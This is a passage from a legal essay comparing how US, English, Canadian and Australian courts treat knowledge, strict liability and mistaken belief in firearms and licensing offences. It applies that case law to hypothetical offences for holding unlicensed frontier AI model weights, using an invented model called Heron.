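The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the government had to prove Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, noted that about half of American homes contained a gun and that buying a rifle in most states was about as easy as buying a car. Even a dangerous thing can be so common that owning one does not alert people to strict rules. A converted rifle might also show no outward sign of the change, so if the government did not have to prove knowledge, someone who had inherited one and left it in the attic could face up to 10 years in prison.

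The government argued that knowledge would be hard to prove. Thomas replied that a jury could infer it from the circumstances, since anyone who had fired the gun would have noticed that it was automatic.

The two decisions are consistent because they concern different elements. *Freed* was about whether the defendant had to know the weapon was unregistered, and *Staples* was about whether he had to know what kind of weapon it was. A person who knew his gun was a machine gun but believed somebody had registered it could still be guilty. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court required knowledge of the defendant's own legal status under a different firearms law.

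Justice Stevens argued in dissent that Congress had originally aimed the Act at gangsters' weapons, which few people would own innocently. He also thought a rifle so easily converted into a machine gun was not a typical household gun. The disagreement was partly about which group of owners to consider. The rule in *Staples* seems obviously fair if the group is everyone with a gun, but the case for it is weaker if the group is everyone with a readily convertible rifle. A court would have the same difficulty with AI, because people who have any model are a very different group from people who have an 800-gigabyte model.

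### English law

English courts also presume that a crime requires a guilty mind. Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, rented a farmhouse near Oxford and sublet rooms to tenants who smoked cannabis there. The prosecution accepted that she did not know about the smoking, but magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for smoking cannabis and fined her £25. The House of Lords quashed her conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Lord Reid explained that if an Act does not mention a mental element, courts presume that Parliament did not intend to make criminals of people who were in no way to blame.

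The prosecution had argued that strict liability would put pressure on thoughtless landlords, and that a court could give an innocent landlord an absolute discharge, which imposes no punishment. But she would still have to go through a trial and be found guilty of a drugs offence.

The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, summarised the English approach in *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984), a case about building work that departed from approved plans. The presumption that an offence requires fault is particularly strong for offences that are "truly criminal". A statute can displace it only by doing so clearly or by necessary implication, and only on a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Even then, strict liability must help to achieve the statute's purpose by encouraging people to be more vigilant.

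English firearms law is much stricter than *Sweet v Parsley* might suggest. In *R v Howells* (1977), a man had bought a revolver that he honestly believed was an antique from the 1860s or 1870s, which would not have needed a certificate. It was a modern fake. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction and treated his belief as irrelevant. This is the closest firearms case to a mistake about frontier weights, because the legal status of a revolver and of model weights depends partly on how they were made. The buyer could have had an expert examine the revolver, but an expert could not determine the legal status of weights by inspecting them.

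Nasir Zahid told police that he had found a package outside his front door and thought it contained bolts or screws left by workmen. It contained 38 bullets. In *Zahid v R* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that this explanation, even if true, was no defence. Lord Pearce's exception in *Warner*, for containers with unexpected contents, does not apply to firearms. The judges relied on *R v Bradish* (1990), where the court had reasoned that firearms are too dangerous to allow such an excuse and that defendants could too easily lie about what they thought a container held.

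However, the court still had to investigate what Zahid had known, because it affected his sentence even though it was not part of the offence. After he pleaded guilty, the judge held a separate hearing on the question, found his story "utterly improbable" and sentenced him to 30 months in prison. If a court can reject a false story at sentencing, it can probably do so at trial too, where the defendant would have a jury.

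The words "strict" and "absolute" can be confusing here because Canadian law uses them differently. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Gregory* (2011), a man said he had found a sawn-off shotgun in a wood and was taking it to the police when they stopped his mother's car. The judges called possession without a certificate an offence of strict rather than absolute liability, because duress or necessity might excuse someone in an extreme case, such as a bystander who disarms a gunman in a school. But taking reasonable care to find out what the object is provides no defence, so Canadian law would class the offence as one of absolute liability.

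Even the strictest English offences require the prosecution to prove some awareness. The UK Supreme Court's *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022) concerned three people who had carried the flag of a banned organisation at a demonstration. The prosecution had to prove that they knew they were carrying a flag, but not that they knew what it represented. Someone who did not know that a flag was stuck to their backpack would be innocent. The maximum sentence was six months, far less than the maximum for most firearms offences.

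### Canada's third category

The Supreme Court of Canada created a formal middle category in *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company's dump polluted a creek and a river. The court divided offences into three groups:

- For a full criminal offence, the prosecution must prove a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.
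- For strict liability, the prosecution proves only the prohibited act, but defendants can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care. They can also rely on a reasonable mistake about the facts.
- For absolute liability, the prosecution proves the act, and reasonable care is no defence.

Canadian courts usually treat regulatory offences as strict liability offences unless the legislature has clearly chosen another category. The prosecution often knows little about a company's internal precautions, so it makes some sense to require the company to prove them.

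In 1985, the same court decided that absolute liability combined with possible imprisonment violates the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*. The British Columbia law it considered imposed at least seven days in prison for driving while prohibited or suspended, even if the driver did not know about the ban. A Canadian law that imprisoned people for holding unlicensed weights even though they had taken reasonable care would almost certainly fail for the same reason. A law that allowed imprisonment but included a due-diligence defence would be more likely to survive. In *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the court let Parliament require a company accused of misleading advertising to prove that it had been careful, although the offence carried a possible prison sentence.

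### The argument for strict liability

The best argument for making it an offence to hold unlicensed frontier weights without proof of fault has four premises:

1. The possible harm is extreme.
2. The people who hold frontier weights are few and expert.
3. The prosecution would find it hard to prove what a holder knew.
4. Strict liability makes holders more careful.

The first premise is plausible for some models, and it is a good reason to get an unlicensed copy out of circulation quickly, but it does not show that the state should punish whoever had it. The authorities can confiscate a dangerous file from an innocent person without convicting them, just as police can remove a grenade that a new homeowner finds in the attic. Extreme danger is also the usual reason for long sentences, and long sentences make courts less willing to convict without fault. The 20-year maximum in the Sanders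 and Casar bill is twice the maximum that troubled the majority in *Staples*.

Whether the second premise is true depends on the model. A developer may share private weights with a cloud company and a few customers, all of whom have specialist staff. Published weights can reach many more people, as the British downloads of Stable Diffusion in the Getty case suggest. Fewer people have the hardware to run a frontier language model, but students, hobbyists and small companies do download large models. They may also get a compressed or fine-tuned version that somebody has renamed, and few of them could work out where it came from.

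The second premise weakens the third. If holders are few and expert, a court can usually infer what they knew, as Stewart argued about regular shippers. An engineer who has read a model's documentation, configured the hardware and discussed its abilities with colleagues will struggle to claim that she didn't know what it was. Downloads also tend to leave records. Knowledge is harder to prove against an amateur with an unlabelled file, but amateurs are also the most likely to be truly ignorant. Prosecutors would have the most trouble with a skilled criminal who uses encryption and avoids leaving messages. Strict liability would make that person easier to convict, but amateurs who didn't know what they had could be convicted too.

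The fourth premise is partly right. If an authority published the hashes of licensed models, a holder could check a file in a few minutes, and the threat of punishment would give people a reason to do it. But care helps only if it can reveal what the file is, which is why Taft's remark in *Balint* that the seller had an opportunity to find out the facts is so important here. A compressed copy has a different hash, and its holder may have no other model to compare it with. Punishing her will not produce more care if she has already done everything a careful person could.

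Strict rules can also discourage people from reporting unlicensed copies. Suppose a university finds an unlicensed copy of Heron on an old server. If its staff could not have known about the file, they may not have possessed it before they found it. But if they knew about the file and reasonably mistook it for something else, they would already have committed an offence under absolute liability. This would give them a good reason to delete it quietly instead of telling the regulator, who might need to know where it came from.

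Carmichael, then a law student at Indiana University, argued in the 1990s that strict criminal liability under American pollution law endangered environmental managers, company executives and the environment. An appeal court had upheld two felony convictions under the Clean Water Act. With model weights, one risk is that good security engineers would avoid jobs in which someone else's hidden mistake could make them criminals.

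The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest for companies that deal in private weights as a business, though even for them it mostly supports a duty to take reasonable care. It is weak for ordinary people who download models.

### Would the holder be surprised?

The reasoning in *Freed* and *Staples* suggests asking whether a person who knew what they had would be surprised to learn that the law regulated it. The answer depends on the kind of holder.

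Someone who buys stolen weights of a model that its developer never released would hardly be surprised to learn that possessing them is a crime. The secrecy and price of the sale should put him on notice, and there is no tradition of innocent people owning such files. If the buyer knows what the file is, *Freed* supports convicting him without proof that he knew it was unlicensed.

By contrast, a student who downloads a popular open-weight model from a public website resembles the owner of an ordinary rifle much more than the owner of a grenade, even if the model turns out to be above the threshold. The developer has invited everyone to take a copy, and millions of people use AI for harmless work. On the reasoning in *Staples*, the prosecution should have to prove that she knew about the features that brought the model within the law.

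The closest match to Staples is someone who downloads what appears to be a small legal assistant but is in fact a compressed version of Heron. The file may show no more outward sign of its origin than his rifle showed of its conversion. Firing an automatic rifle reveals that it is automatic, whereas using a model may reveal that it is surprisingly capable but not that its training took more than a particular number of operations. The prosecution would therefore find knowledge harder to prove than Thomas expected for guns, but it would also be less fair to assume that the holder had it.

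The best reply comes from Stevens's dissent. A person who stores hundreds of gigabytes of weights and rents the hardware to run them is not a casual user, and it may be reasonable to expect them to check the rules. This reply will probably become stronger as AI laws become better known. However, the government also argued in *Staples* that guns were already subject to many regulations, and the majority did not think this was enough. It cited an earlier case in which the prosecution had to prove that the defendant knew his possession of food stamps was unauthorised, even though food stamps were heavily regulated.

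Courts rely on these cases mainly when a statute does not specify a mental element. The 2024 American model bill may have omitted one, since thezvi's account mentions no state of mind for using a frontier model without a permit. A judge might have accepted strict liability because the offence was only a misdemeanour, or might have required knowledge because so many people use AI innocently. Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by stating the fault required for each element.

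### Four designs compared

The most difficult element for model weights is whether the model is above the legal threshold. A legislature could deal with a holder's mistake about it in four ways:

- **Absolute liability:** the mistake is irrelevant, however careful the holder was.
- **Strict liability with a due-diligence defence:** the holder is guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable care.
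- **Negligence:** the holder is guilty if the prosecution proves that a careful person in her position would have realised.
- **Knowledge:** the holder is guilty only if the prosecution proves that she knew.

The two middle designs, a due-diligence defence and a negligence standard, require roughly the same care. The defendant has to prove it took that care under a due-diligence defence, whereas the prosecution has to prove a lack of care under a negligence standard. This matters most when the evidence is thin. A small laboratory that checked a model's documentation but kept no notes might be convicted if it had to prove due diligence, but acquitted if the prosecution had to prove negligence.

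The following example uses invented numbers. Investigators find 1,000 people who each hold a renamed, compressed copy of Heron without a licence. Of these, 600 were careful. They read the download page, which falsely listed the model as below the threshold, and had no reason to doubt it. Another 300 were careless and ignored obvious warnings. The remaining 100 knew what they had.

Suppose that 10% of the careful holders cannot prove their care because they kept no records, and that 5% of the careless and knowing holders fool the court into thinking they were careful. If the prosecution has to prove negligence, it succeeds against 1% of the careful holders, 80% of the careless ones and 90% of the knowing ones. If it has to prove knowledge, it succeeds against none of the careful holders, 2% of the careless ones and 70% of the knowing ones. The numbers of convictions would be:

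| Design | Careful (600) | Careless (300) | Knowing (100) | All convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Due-diligence defence | 60 | 285 | 95 | 440 |
| Negligence | 6 | 240 | 90 | 336 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 6 | 70 | 76 |

Replacing the due-diligence defence with absolute liability convicts the last five knowing holders, but also another 540 careful people. It is hard to imagine a danger that would justify this, especially if the authorities can remove the copies anyway.

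The choice between knowledge and negligence is less obvious. Under a knowledge requirement, 30 of the 100 knowing holders escape conviction. A negligence standard convicts 20 of those 30, but also six careful people and an additional 234 careless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how blameworthy carelessness is and how severe the sentence would be. A fine seems a reasonable penalty for ignoring an obvious warning, but ten years in prison would seem too harsh.

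The mix of holders also matters. Suppose the weights had never been published and that, of 1,000 people with a copy, 600 knew what it was, 300 were careless and 100 were careful. With the same rates of proof, moving from knowledge to negligence would convict 120 more knowing holders and one careful person. Absolute liability would still do badly, convicting 30 more knowing holders and 90 more careful ones than a due-diligence defence would.

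A sensible law could create two offences. The more serious one, with a possible prison sentence, should require proof that the holder knew the file contained a frontier model or was reckless about whether it did. Recklessness would cover a buyer who suspects that a cheap file is stolen and decides not to check. A lesser offence, punishable by a fine, could apply to companies that store or supply large models as a business, with a defence for those that took reasonable care. These companies are best placed to keep records, and individuals such as students would not have to prove that they took care.

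The authority could also make knowledge easier to prove by giving people notice. If it found that a public file called "legal assistant" was really Heron, it could publish the file's name and hash and ask the website to warn everyone who had downloaded it. A person who received the warning and kept the file for another month could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Notice would also give honest holders a chance to delete the file before anyone prosecuted them, though it would not reach a thief who stays hidden.

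## Mistaken belief that a copy is licensed

A holder may know exactly what a file contains and still be wrong about whether a licence covers it. She could be making one of three kinds of mistake:

- A mistake of fact, when she is wrong about something that exists or has happened. She might rely on a forged licence, or on a label that gives the wrong name for a model.
- A mistake about the criminal law, when she doesn't know that people need a licence to hold the weights.
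- A collateral mistake, when she knows about the requirement but misunderstands a separate legal question on which her guilt depends. She might think that her licence for Heron also covers a fine-tuned version.

Courts in the United States, Canada and Australia generally excuse reasonable mistakes of fact but not ignorance of the criminal law. They disagree about collateral mistakes, the kind that honest companies would probably make most often.

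### A handgun in the wrong province

Erin MacDonald had a Canadian firearms licence and a handgun registered in his name. He was also authorised to carry it between his home in Calgary and shooting ranges and border crossings in Alberta. In December 2009, police went to his flat in Halifax about loud music, and he came to the door holding the loaded gun. Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence to possess a loaded restricted firearm in a place that the holder's licence or authorisation does not cover, and neither of his covered Halifax.

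In *R. v. MacDonald* (2012), the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal acquitted MacDonald of possessing a loaded restricted firearm in a place where he was not authorised to have it. The majority accepted that he honestly believed his licence extended to Halifax, and treated the belief as a mistake of fact. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the conviction in *R. v. MacDonald (E.)* (2014). It held that the prosecution had to prove that he knew he had a loaded restricted firearm and intended to have it in that place, but not that he knew this was unauthorised, because ignorance of the law is no excuse under the Criminal Code.

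The offence carried a minimum sentence of three years. In *R v MacDonald* (2014), the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal struck down that minimum because it could be cruel and unusual punishment in other reasonably imaginable cases, though not in MacDonald's. The majority thought he deserved another 18 months in prison but, in the exceptional circumstances, permanently stayed the sentence, so he did not have to serve it.

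An Alberta case from the same year is even more like a dispute about the scope of a licence. In *R. v. Legrande (R.H.) et al* (2014), two hunters did not realise that the land they were on was legally a wildlife sanctuary and that any authorisation they had to hunt did not cover it. The court called this a mistake of law. Under these decisions, a company that sincerely misread its licence for Heron would probably be guilty.

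### A student at a firing range

Hamid Rehaif went to the United States on a student visa. His university dismissed him for poor grades and told him he would lose his immigration status unless he transferred or left the country. He did neither, and later shot two guns at a firing range. Federal law prohibits people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing firearms, and anyone who "knowingly violates" the prohibition faces up to 10 years in prison. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove Rehaif knew he was there unlawfully. The jury found him guilty, and he received an 18-month sentence.

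The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this result by seven votes to two in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that possessing a gun can be entirely innocent, so only Rehaif's status made his conduct criminal. If prosecutors did not have to prove that defendants knew their status, the law might apply to someone who had entered the country unlawfully as a small child and never knew it. Breyer also cited a man whose trial judge had repeatedly and wrongly told him that he would leave the courtroom without a felony conviction.

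The government argued that immigration status is a legal question and that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Breyer replied that this maxim normally applies to people who do not know a criminal statute exists, not to someone whose mistake about a collateral legal matter leaves him without the knowledge the offence requires. Rehaif could not have escaped conviction by saying that he knew he was in the country unlawfully but had never heard of the gun law.

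Breyer relied on *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the food-stamp case that the majority in *Staples* also cited, because it required the defendant to know something that was itself a question of law. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court extended similar reasoning to doctors accused of prescribing drugs unlawfully. Once a doctor had produced evidence of authorisation, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended that his prescriptions were unauthorised. A company with a licence for some copies of Heron but not others would be in a similar position.

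These decisions do not guarantee that every American holder could rely on an honest mistake. Breyer noted that the Court has usually allowed convictions without proof of knowledge only for regulatory offences with minor penalties. But the defendants in *Freed* faced a serious charge, and prosecutors still did not have to prove they knew their grenades were unregistered. The statute in that case did not contain the word "knowingly". If a law on weights also omitted it, the result would be much harder to predict.

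### Why the courts disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the statutes. Congress wrote "knowingly" into the penalty for Rehaif's offence, while the Canadian offence does not mention knowledge of the licence. Section 92 of Canada's Criminal Code creates a separate offence for people who possess a firearm knowing that they have no licence for it. A Canadian court could reasonably infer that Parliament did not mean to require that knowledge elsewhere.

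The courts also draw the boundary of "the law" in different places. If the statute required knowledge, an American court would probably treat MacDonald's belief as a collateral mistake, even though the scope of a gun licence is part of the licensing system itself. The rules that the defendant misunderstood in the food-stamp case were likewise part of the food-stamp system. The fact that immigration law is separate from gun law is therefore probably not enough to reconcile *Rehaif* with *MacDonald*.

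Excusing any sincere belief gives companies less reason to read their licences, while excusing none makes a company criminally liable even if it read its licence carefully and misunderstood an unclear condition. The Canadian rule is easier to defend when a licence names a city than when it covers a model "and minor modifications", because lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether a particular fine-tuned version counts as minor. A reasonableness test handles both problems better because it excuses a company that read its licence carefully but not one that never read it.

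### Australian drivers and fishermen

Australian courts have used such a test for decades, but mostly for mistakes of fact. In *Proudman v Dayman* (1941), the High Court of Australia considered the case of Annie Proudman, who had let a man without a current licence drive a car in South Australia and said she had believed he was licensed. Justice Dixon wrote that prosecutors did not have to prove she knew otherwise, but that an honest and reasonable belief in facts that would have made her conduct innocent could excuse her. He thought the presumption in favour of this defence was weak for safety laws but saw no reason to exclude it here. Justice McTiernan would not have allowed the defence.

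Proudman lost anyway because her reasons for the belief were not convincing. Dixon doubted whether she had thought about the man's licence at all. He did not decide who should bear the final burden of proof. Later Australian cases settled that the defendant has to point to some evidence of a reasonable mistake, and the prosecution then has to disprove the mistake.

The High Court of Australia's *Ostrowski v Palmer* (2004) shows how harsh it can be to limit the defence to mistakes of fact. Palmer, a professional fisherman in Western Australia, asked the fisheries department for the current rules on catching rock lobsters. An employee photocopied what he believed was the complete set, but it left out a regulation that banned commercial lobster fishing near Quobba Point. Palmer set 54 pots there. A magistrate found that he had acted honestly and reasonably but still had to convict him. Palmer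 had to pay a $500 fine, a mandatory further penalty of $27,600 based on the value of the catch, and $2,000 in costs.

A state appeal court overturned the conviction, but the High Court restored it. Palmer knew that he had a commercial licence, what he was catching and where he was. He might have had a defence if he had entered the closed waters because of a navigational error, but his mistake was about whether a regulation existed. Two of the judges, Callinan and Heydon, said the decision to press the case looked like "an act of mindless oppression".

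Justice McHugh contrasted Palmer with another lobster fisherman, who had sold undersized lobsters but reasonably believed they were long enough. His mistake of fact excused him. If he had measured the lobsters correctly but been wrong about the legal minimum, he would have had no defence. The same distinction would apply to a threshold for model weights of, say, 10^26 operations. If Heron took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a holder who reasonably believes it took 5 × 10^25 makes a mistake of fact. A holder who knows the correct figure but thinks the threshold is 2 × 10^26 makes a mistake of law.

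Licence status is harder to classify because it depends on both facts and law. McHugh discussed a 1937 bigamy case, *Thomas v The King*, in which a man believed his wife's divorce from an earlier husband had never become final. If he had been right, his marriage to her would have been invalid, leaving him free to marry someone else. The High Court allowed the defence because whether a court had made the final divorce order was a question of fact. Chief Justice Latham added that a vague belief that the divorce had somehow been ineffective might have been a mistake of law. By the same reasoning, a company that wrongly thinks the authority has issued its renewal has a better defence than one that knows it has no renewal but thinks the old licence remains valid.

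Australian states do not all treat mistakes about driving licences in the same way. In the District Court of Queensland's *Scrivens v Queensland Police Service* (2017), a driver thought that obtaining a provisional licence had cancelled the penalty points on her learner's licence. The judge held that her mistake was one of law because the suspension was automatic. Only a mistake about the events that led to the suspension could have been one of fact. In a 2010 decision published by Queensland Judgments, another Queensland court reached a similar conclusion about a woman who had received a licence card while disqualified. By contrast, Mondaq's *Strict and absolute liability offences in NSW* describes not knowing about a suspension as a mistake of fact in New South Wales.

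### Defences in New South Wales firearms law

New South Wales firearms law also allows some defences of ignorance. Under the 2015 amendments published by NSW Legislation, possessing a firearm that is stolen or has a defaced identification mark carries up to 14 years in prison. Defendants escape conviction if they prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that the firearm was stolen or its mark defaced. The state's blueprint offence has a similar defence for people who did not know they had the file. None of these provisions includes a defence for people who wrongly believed they had a licence.

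The difference makes sense because a buyer may have no way to discover that a gun is stolen, but can usually read their own licence. The rule on unregistered firearms follows the same logic. According to Mondaq, a person who reasonably did not know that a gun was unregistered has a defence only if they were not its owner. For the basic offence of unauthorised possession, Mondaq's *Firearms laws and licences in New South Wales* lists only two things the prosecution must prove: that the defendant possessed or used a firearm, and that no licence or permit authorised it.

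The general defence from *Proudman v Dayman* might still help someone who made a reasonable mistake of fact about a licence. A prosecutor could reply that the legislature listed the excuses it wanted and left this one out. A law on weights should settle the point expressly, because many holders would depend on a licence that they did not apply for and may never have seen. A hospital with a sealed server, for example, might rely on the developer's licence. The hospital is in much the same position as someone who borrows an unregistered gun, and a reasonable mistake should excuse it.

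### Duties that nobody announced

Ignorance of the criminal law can occasionally be an excuse when the state has given people no reason to suspect that they have a legal duty. The leading American example is *Lambert v. California*, in which a woman was excused for not registering with the city of Los Angeles, where she had lived for more than seven years. The trial court had fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

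The US Supreme Court overturned her conviction by five votes to four. Justice Douglas emphasised that her conduct was wholly passive, and that she had no chance to register and avoid punishment once she learned of the duty. Justice Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would be an isolated exception, and later courts have applied it narrowly.

The decision would help an AI company much less than it would help the owner of a long-forgotten download, because a court could expect the company to follow the laws of its own industry. It would also be less help to someone who downloads a model after the law takes effect, because that person is not wholly passive.

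### Advice from officials

American and Canadian courts make a broader exception for people who relied on wrong advice from the state. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police officials told civil rights demonstrators they could gather across the street from a courthouse. The state then prosecuted their leader for demonstrating near it. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the state could not fairly punish him for doing what its officials had allowed. In a 1973 pollution case, the same court held that a company should have a chance to show that official regulations had misled it.

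American lawyers often call this defence entrapment by estoppel. The adviser generally has to work for the government that is prosecuting, so a state official's assurance would not usually protect a company from a federal charge. This could be a serious risk for companies if both levels of government regulated AI.

The Canadian term is officially induced error. It developed from Chief Justice Lamer's separate opinion in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Jorgensen (R.) et al* (1995), about a man who sold sex films that the Ontario Film Rating Board had approved. The majority set aside his convictions because there was no evidence that he had the necessary knowledge of their contents. Lamer thought the board's approval could also be a reason not to convict.

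The Supreme Court of Canada adopted his approach in *Lévis v Tétreault* (2006). Defendants must show that they considered whether their conduct was legal, consulted an appropriate official, received reasonable but wrong advice and relied on it. If they succeed, the court stays the proceedings instead of acquitting them, since they committed the offence. A company in that case could not use the defence because it had asked only about the practice of sending renewal notices, not about its legal obligations.

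Australian law is stricter. The High Court treated the official advice in Palmer's case as irrelevant to his defence of mistake of fact. It did not decide whether Australia should recognise a separate defence like the Canadian one, because he had raised that argument too late. The law firm Armstrong Legal reports that a New South Wales court followed the High Court's decision in *Environment Protection Authority v Unomedical Pty Limited (No 3)* (2010), refusing to accept wrong official advice as a defence. A court can still take such advice into account at sentencing. In a 2013 driving case summarised by LEAP Legal Software, a judge dismissed the charge because an official had given the driver misleading advice. The judge used section 10 of the state's sentencing law, which lets a court find someone guilty without recording a conviction.

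The Canadian rule seems fairest for weights. It rewards holders for asking the regulator, and the state can prevent further mistakes by correcting its advice. A holder who has to rely on lenient sentencing still faces a trial and, under a law with mandatory penalties like the one in Palmer's case, possibly a large bill.

### Six cases involving Heron

The likely outcome of a mistake about a licence depends heavily on how a legislature words the offence. Suppose each country follows its leading case. The American statute punishes people who "knowingly" hold frontier weights without a licence that covers them. The Canadian one does not mention knowledge of the licence. The Australian one imposes strict liability about the licence but allows the defence of honest and reasonable mistake of fact. Then consider these holders:

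1. A company's licence expired on June 30, but its compliance manager misread the date as December 31.
2. A company with a licence for Heron fine-tunes the model and wrongly thinks the licence covers the result.
3. A university buys a server with Heron installed, and the supplier hands over a convincing forged licence in the university's name.
4. A student downloads Heron under the name "legal assistant", with a false figure for its training computation.
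5. A company asks the national regulator whether its licence covers a backup site, and the responsible official wrongly says yes in writing.
6. The authority withdraws a hospital's licence overnight in an unpublished letter to the developer and does not tell the hospital.

| Holder's mistake | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed licence | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Uncertain, and may vary by state |
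| Fine-tuned version | Probably not guilty | Very likely guilty | Probably guilty |
| Forged licence | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty if the belief was reasonable |
| Mislabelled file | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty if the belief was reasonable |
| Wrong official advice | Probably not guilty | Probably a stay | Probably guilty, perhaps with no conviction recorded |
| Unannounced withdrawal | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty, but uncertain |

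The compliance manager's mistake about the date is arguably factual, so her argument is better than MacDonald's. But a Canadian court might compare her to the driver in *Lévis v Tétreault*, who confused his licence's expiry date with a payment deadline and waited for a renewal notice. The Supreme Court of Nova Scotia's *R. v. Prest* (2011) explains that the lower courts in the driver's case had confused passivity with diligence. By contrast, in a 2015 case described by LEAP Legal Software, a New South Wales court accepted the mistake of a man whose vehicle registration had lapsed after the renewal notice went to his old address, even though his windscreen label showed the expiry date. A Queensland court might call the same belief a mistake of law.

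American prosecutors would look for evidence that the company knew its licence did not cover the fine-tuned model. A lawyer's email warning of this could be enough. In Canada, *MacDonald* and the hunting case both suggest that the company would be guilty. An Australian court would probably agree, because the company knows what the licence contains and what it has done to the model. The result could change if its engineers had reasonably mistaken the fine-tuned file for the original, since that would be a mistake of fact.

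*MacDonald* does not quite settle the case of the forged licence. The prosecution would not have to prove that the university knew its possession was unauthorised. However, the university's mistake is about whether a document is genuine, so excusing it would not conflict with the rule on ignorance of the law. The university's defence would be weaker if the supplier had issued a "licence" in its own name. In an English case from 1972 that McHugh discussed in *Ostrowski v Palmer*, a trader kept a stall on a highway after consulting officials. None of them had the power to authorise it, so his belief that he had lawful authority was a mistake of law. A university that thought a supplier could grant a public licence would be making a similar mistake.

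The student with the mislabelled file has the easiest defence, because she does not know that she has a frontier model. An English court might still convict her if it followed the reasoning in *Howells*, which concerned a fake antique revolver.

Prosecution is hardest to justify in the case of the unannounced withdrawal. In the United States, the hospital would lack the necessary knowledge and could also rely on *Lambert*. Canadian courts have distinguished between licences that end automatically and those that end when an official acts. Two earlier Nova Scotia cases reviewed in *Prest* show the difference. In one, a driver's licence was revoked automatically when he lost an appeal. He was guilty even though the official notice had not arrived, because his lawyer had told him about the loss. In the other, the suspension required the registrar to act, and the judge thought natural justice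 required notice because the driver could not otherwise know when the suspension began. That driver still lost because he had not reported his new address. The hospital's licence also ended only because an official acted, in this case by writing a letter, but the hospital has done nothing comparable to the driver's failure to report his address.

The Australian result is less certain. Queensland's Criminal Code excuses people who break a statutory instrument if they did not know about it and nobody had published it or otherwise made it reasonably available to those it affected. A letter withdrawing one licence may not count as a statutory instrument. If it does not, the hospital would have to argue that its ignorance of the letter was a mistake of fact. That argument is plausible but might fail if the court treated licence status as a question of law. The American export letters of June 2026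 raised a milder version of this problem because they went to the company they restricted.

### Making licence status easier to check

A public register would prevent several of these mistakes. The university could look up the number on its forged licence, and the compliance manager could check the expiry date. The register would be less help to the company that fine-tuned Heron unless the entry stated which modifications the licence covered. Listing the exact location of every copy would help thieves, so the public version should probably give only the holder, the model, the expiry date and the permitted modifications. If the register wrongly shows a licence as valid, a holder who relies on it should not be guilty of an offence. But a company that never checked the register would find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

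Notice before revocation would help the hospital if the notice arrived. Under the Queensland rules in *Scrivens*, drivers with too many points have at least 21 days to choose between a suspension and a year of good behaviour. However, posting a notice to a person's last known address counts as serving it. In *Prest*, a courier letter about a suspension never reached the driver, and a post office clerk found it in a drawer about six months after the registrar sent it. An authority that licenses a small number of organisations could make notice more reliable by requiring each of them to name two contacts, sending notices electronically and telephoning anyone who doesn't acknowledge them.

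Three weeks' warning would be too long if the authority had evidence that a holder was about to leak its weights. The authority could then order the holder to lock the files immediately, and any offence of unlicensed possession would begin only after the holder received the order.

A grace period of perhaps 30 days would deal with most lapsed licences. The holder could keep the weights in secure storage while it renewed the licence or deleted them, but could not run or copy them. The extra month adds little risk, since a dishonest company could have made a secret copy at any point while its licence was valid. Companies that lose their licence because of poor security should not get a grace period, since leaving the files where they are could be dangerous.

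None of these measures would fully resolve a sincere dispute about what a licence covers, so the law also needs a defence of reasonable mistake that applies to both facts and the scope of a licence. The New South Wales provisions on stolen guns offer suitable wording. The holder would have to prove that she did not know the copy was unlicensed and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This reverses the burden of proof, but a licensed company can usually meet it by producing its licence, register searches and correspondence with the regulator.

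Companies might try to exploit the defence by paying lawyers to say that their copies are licensed. A court could therefore ask whether the company had sought a ruling from the regulator, especially if rulings were quick and free. The regulator could also publish its rulings, so that once one company had asked whether a 4-bit version of Heron needed a separate licence, all the others would know the answer.

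The reverse burden is less suitable for an offence that can lead to prison. For such an offence, prosecutors should have to prove knowledge or recklessness about the missing licence as well as about the model.

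## Civil liability and penalties for unlicensed copies

A company that misreads its licence probably should not face prosecution, but the regulator may still want to fine it, and anyone harmed by an unlicensed copy will want compensation. The rules for civil liability can differ from those for criminal liability, as they have in US export law for decades.

### Fines without fault in export law

Violating American export law is a crime only if done wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Under the US Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, offenders face a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties, and for many violations it does not have to prove that the exporter knew anything was wrong.

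The maximum civil penalty is currently $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. The dollar figure dates from January 2025. The government normally raises it every year but did not in 2026, because a shutdown stopped officials from publishing the inflation data for October 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Commerce Department can also revoke a company's licence or ban it from exporting.

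In 2017, the bureau accused the courier FedEx of helping to export aircraft parts and equipment without the required licences 53 times. FedEx's screening software allegedly flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched an entry on the government's list. The company paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that the department could not hold it strictly liable for helping with someone else's violation. It lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Congress had ruled out the usual kind of judicial review, so FedEx had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. The decision is therefore weaker support for strict liability than it looks. But the D.C. Circuit (1993) had already agreed with a Commerce official, in a case about signal generators sent from Germany to Iran, that civil penalties did not require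 proof of knowledge.

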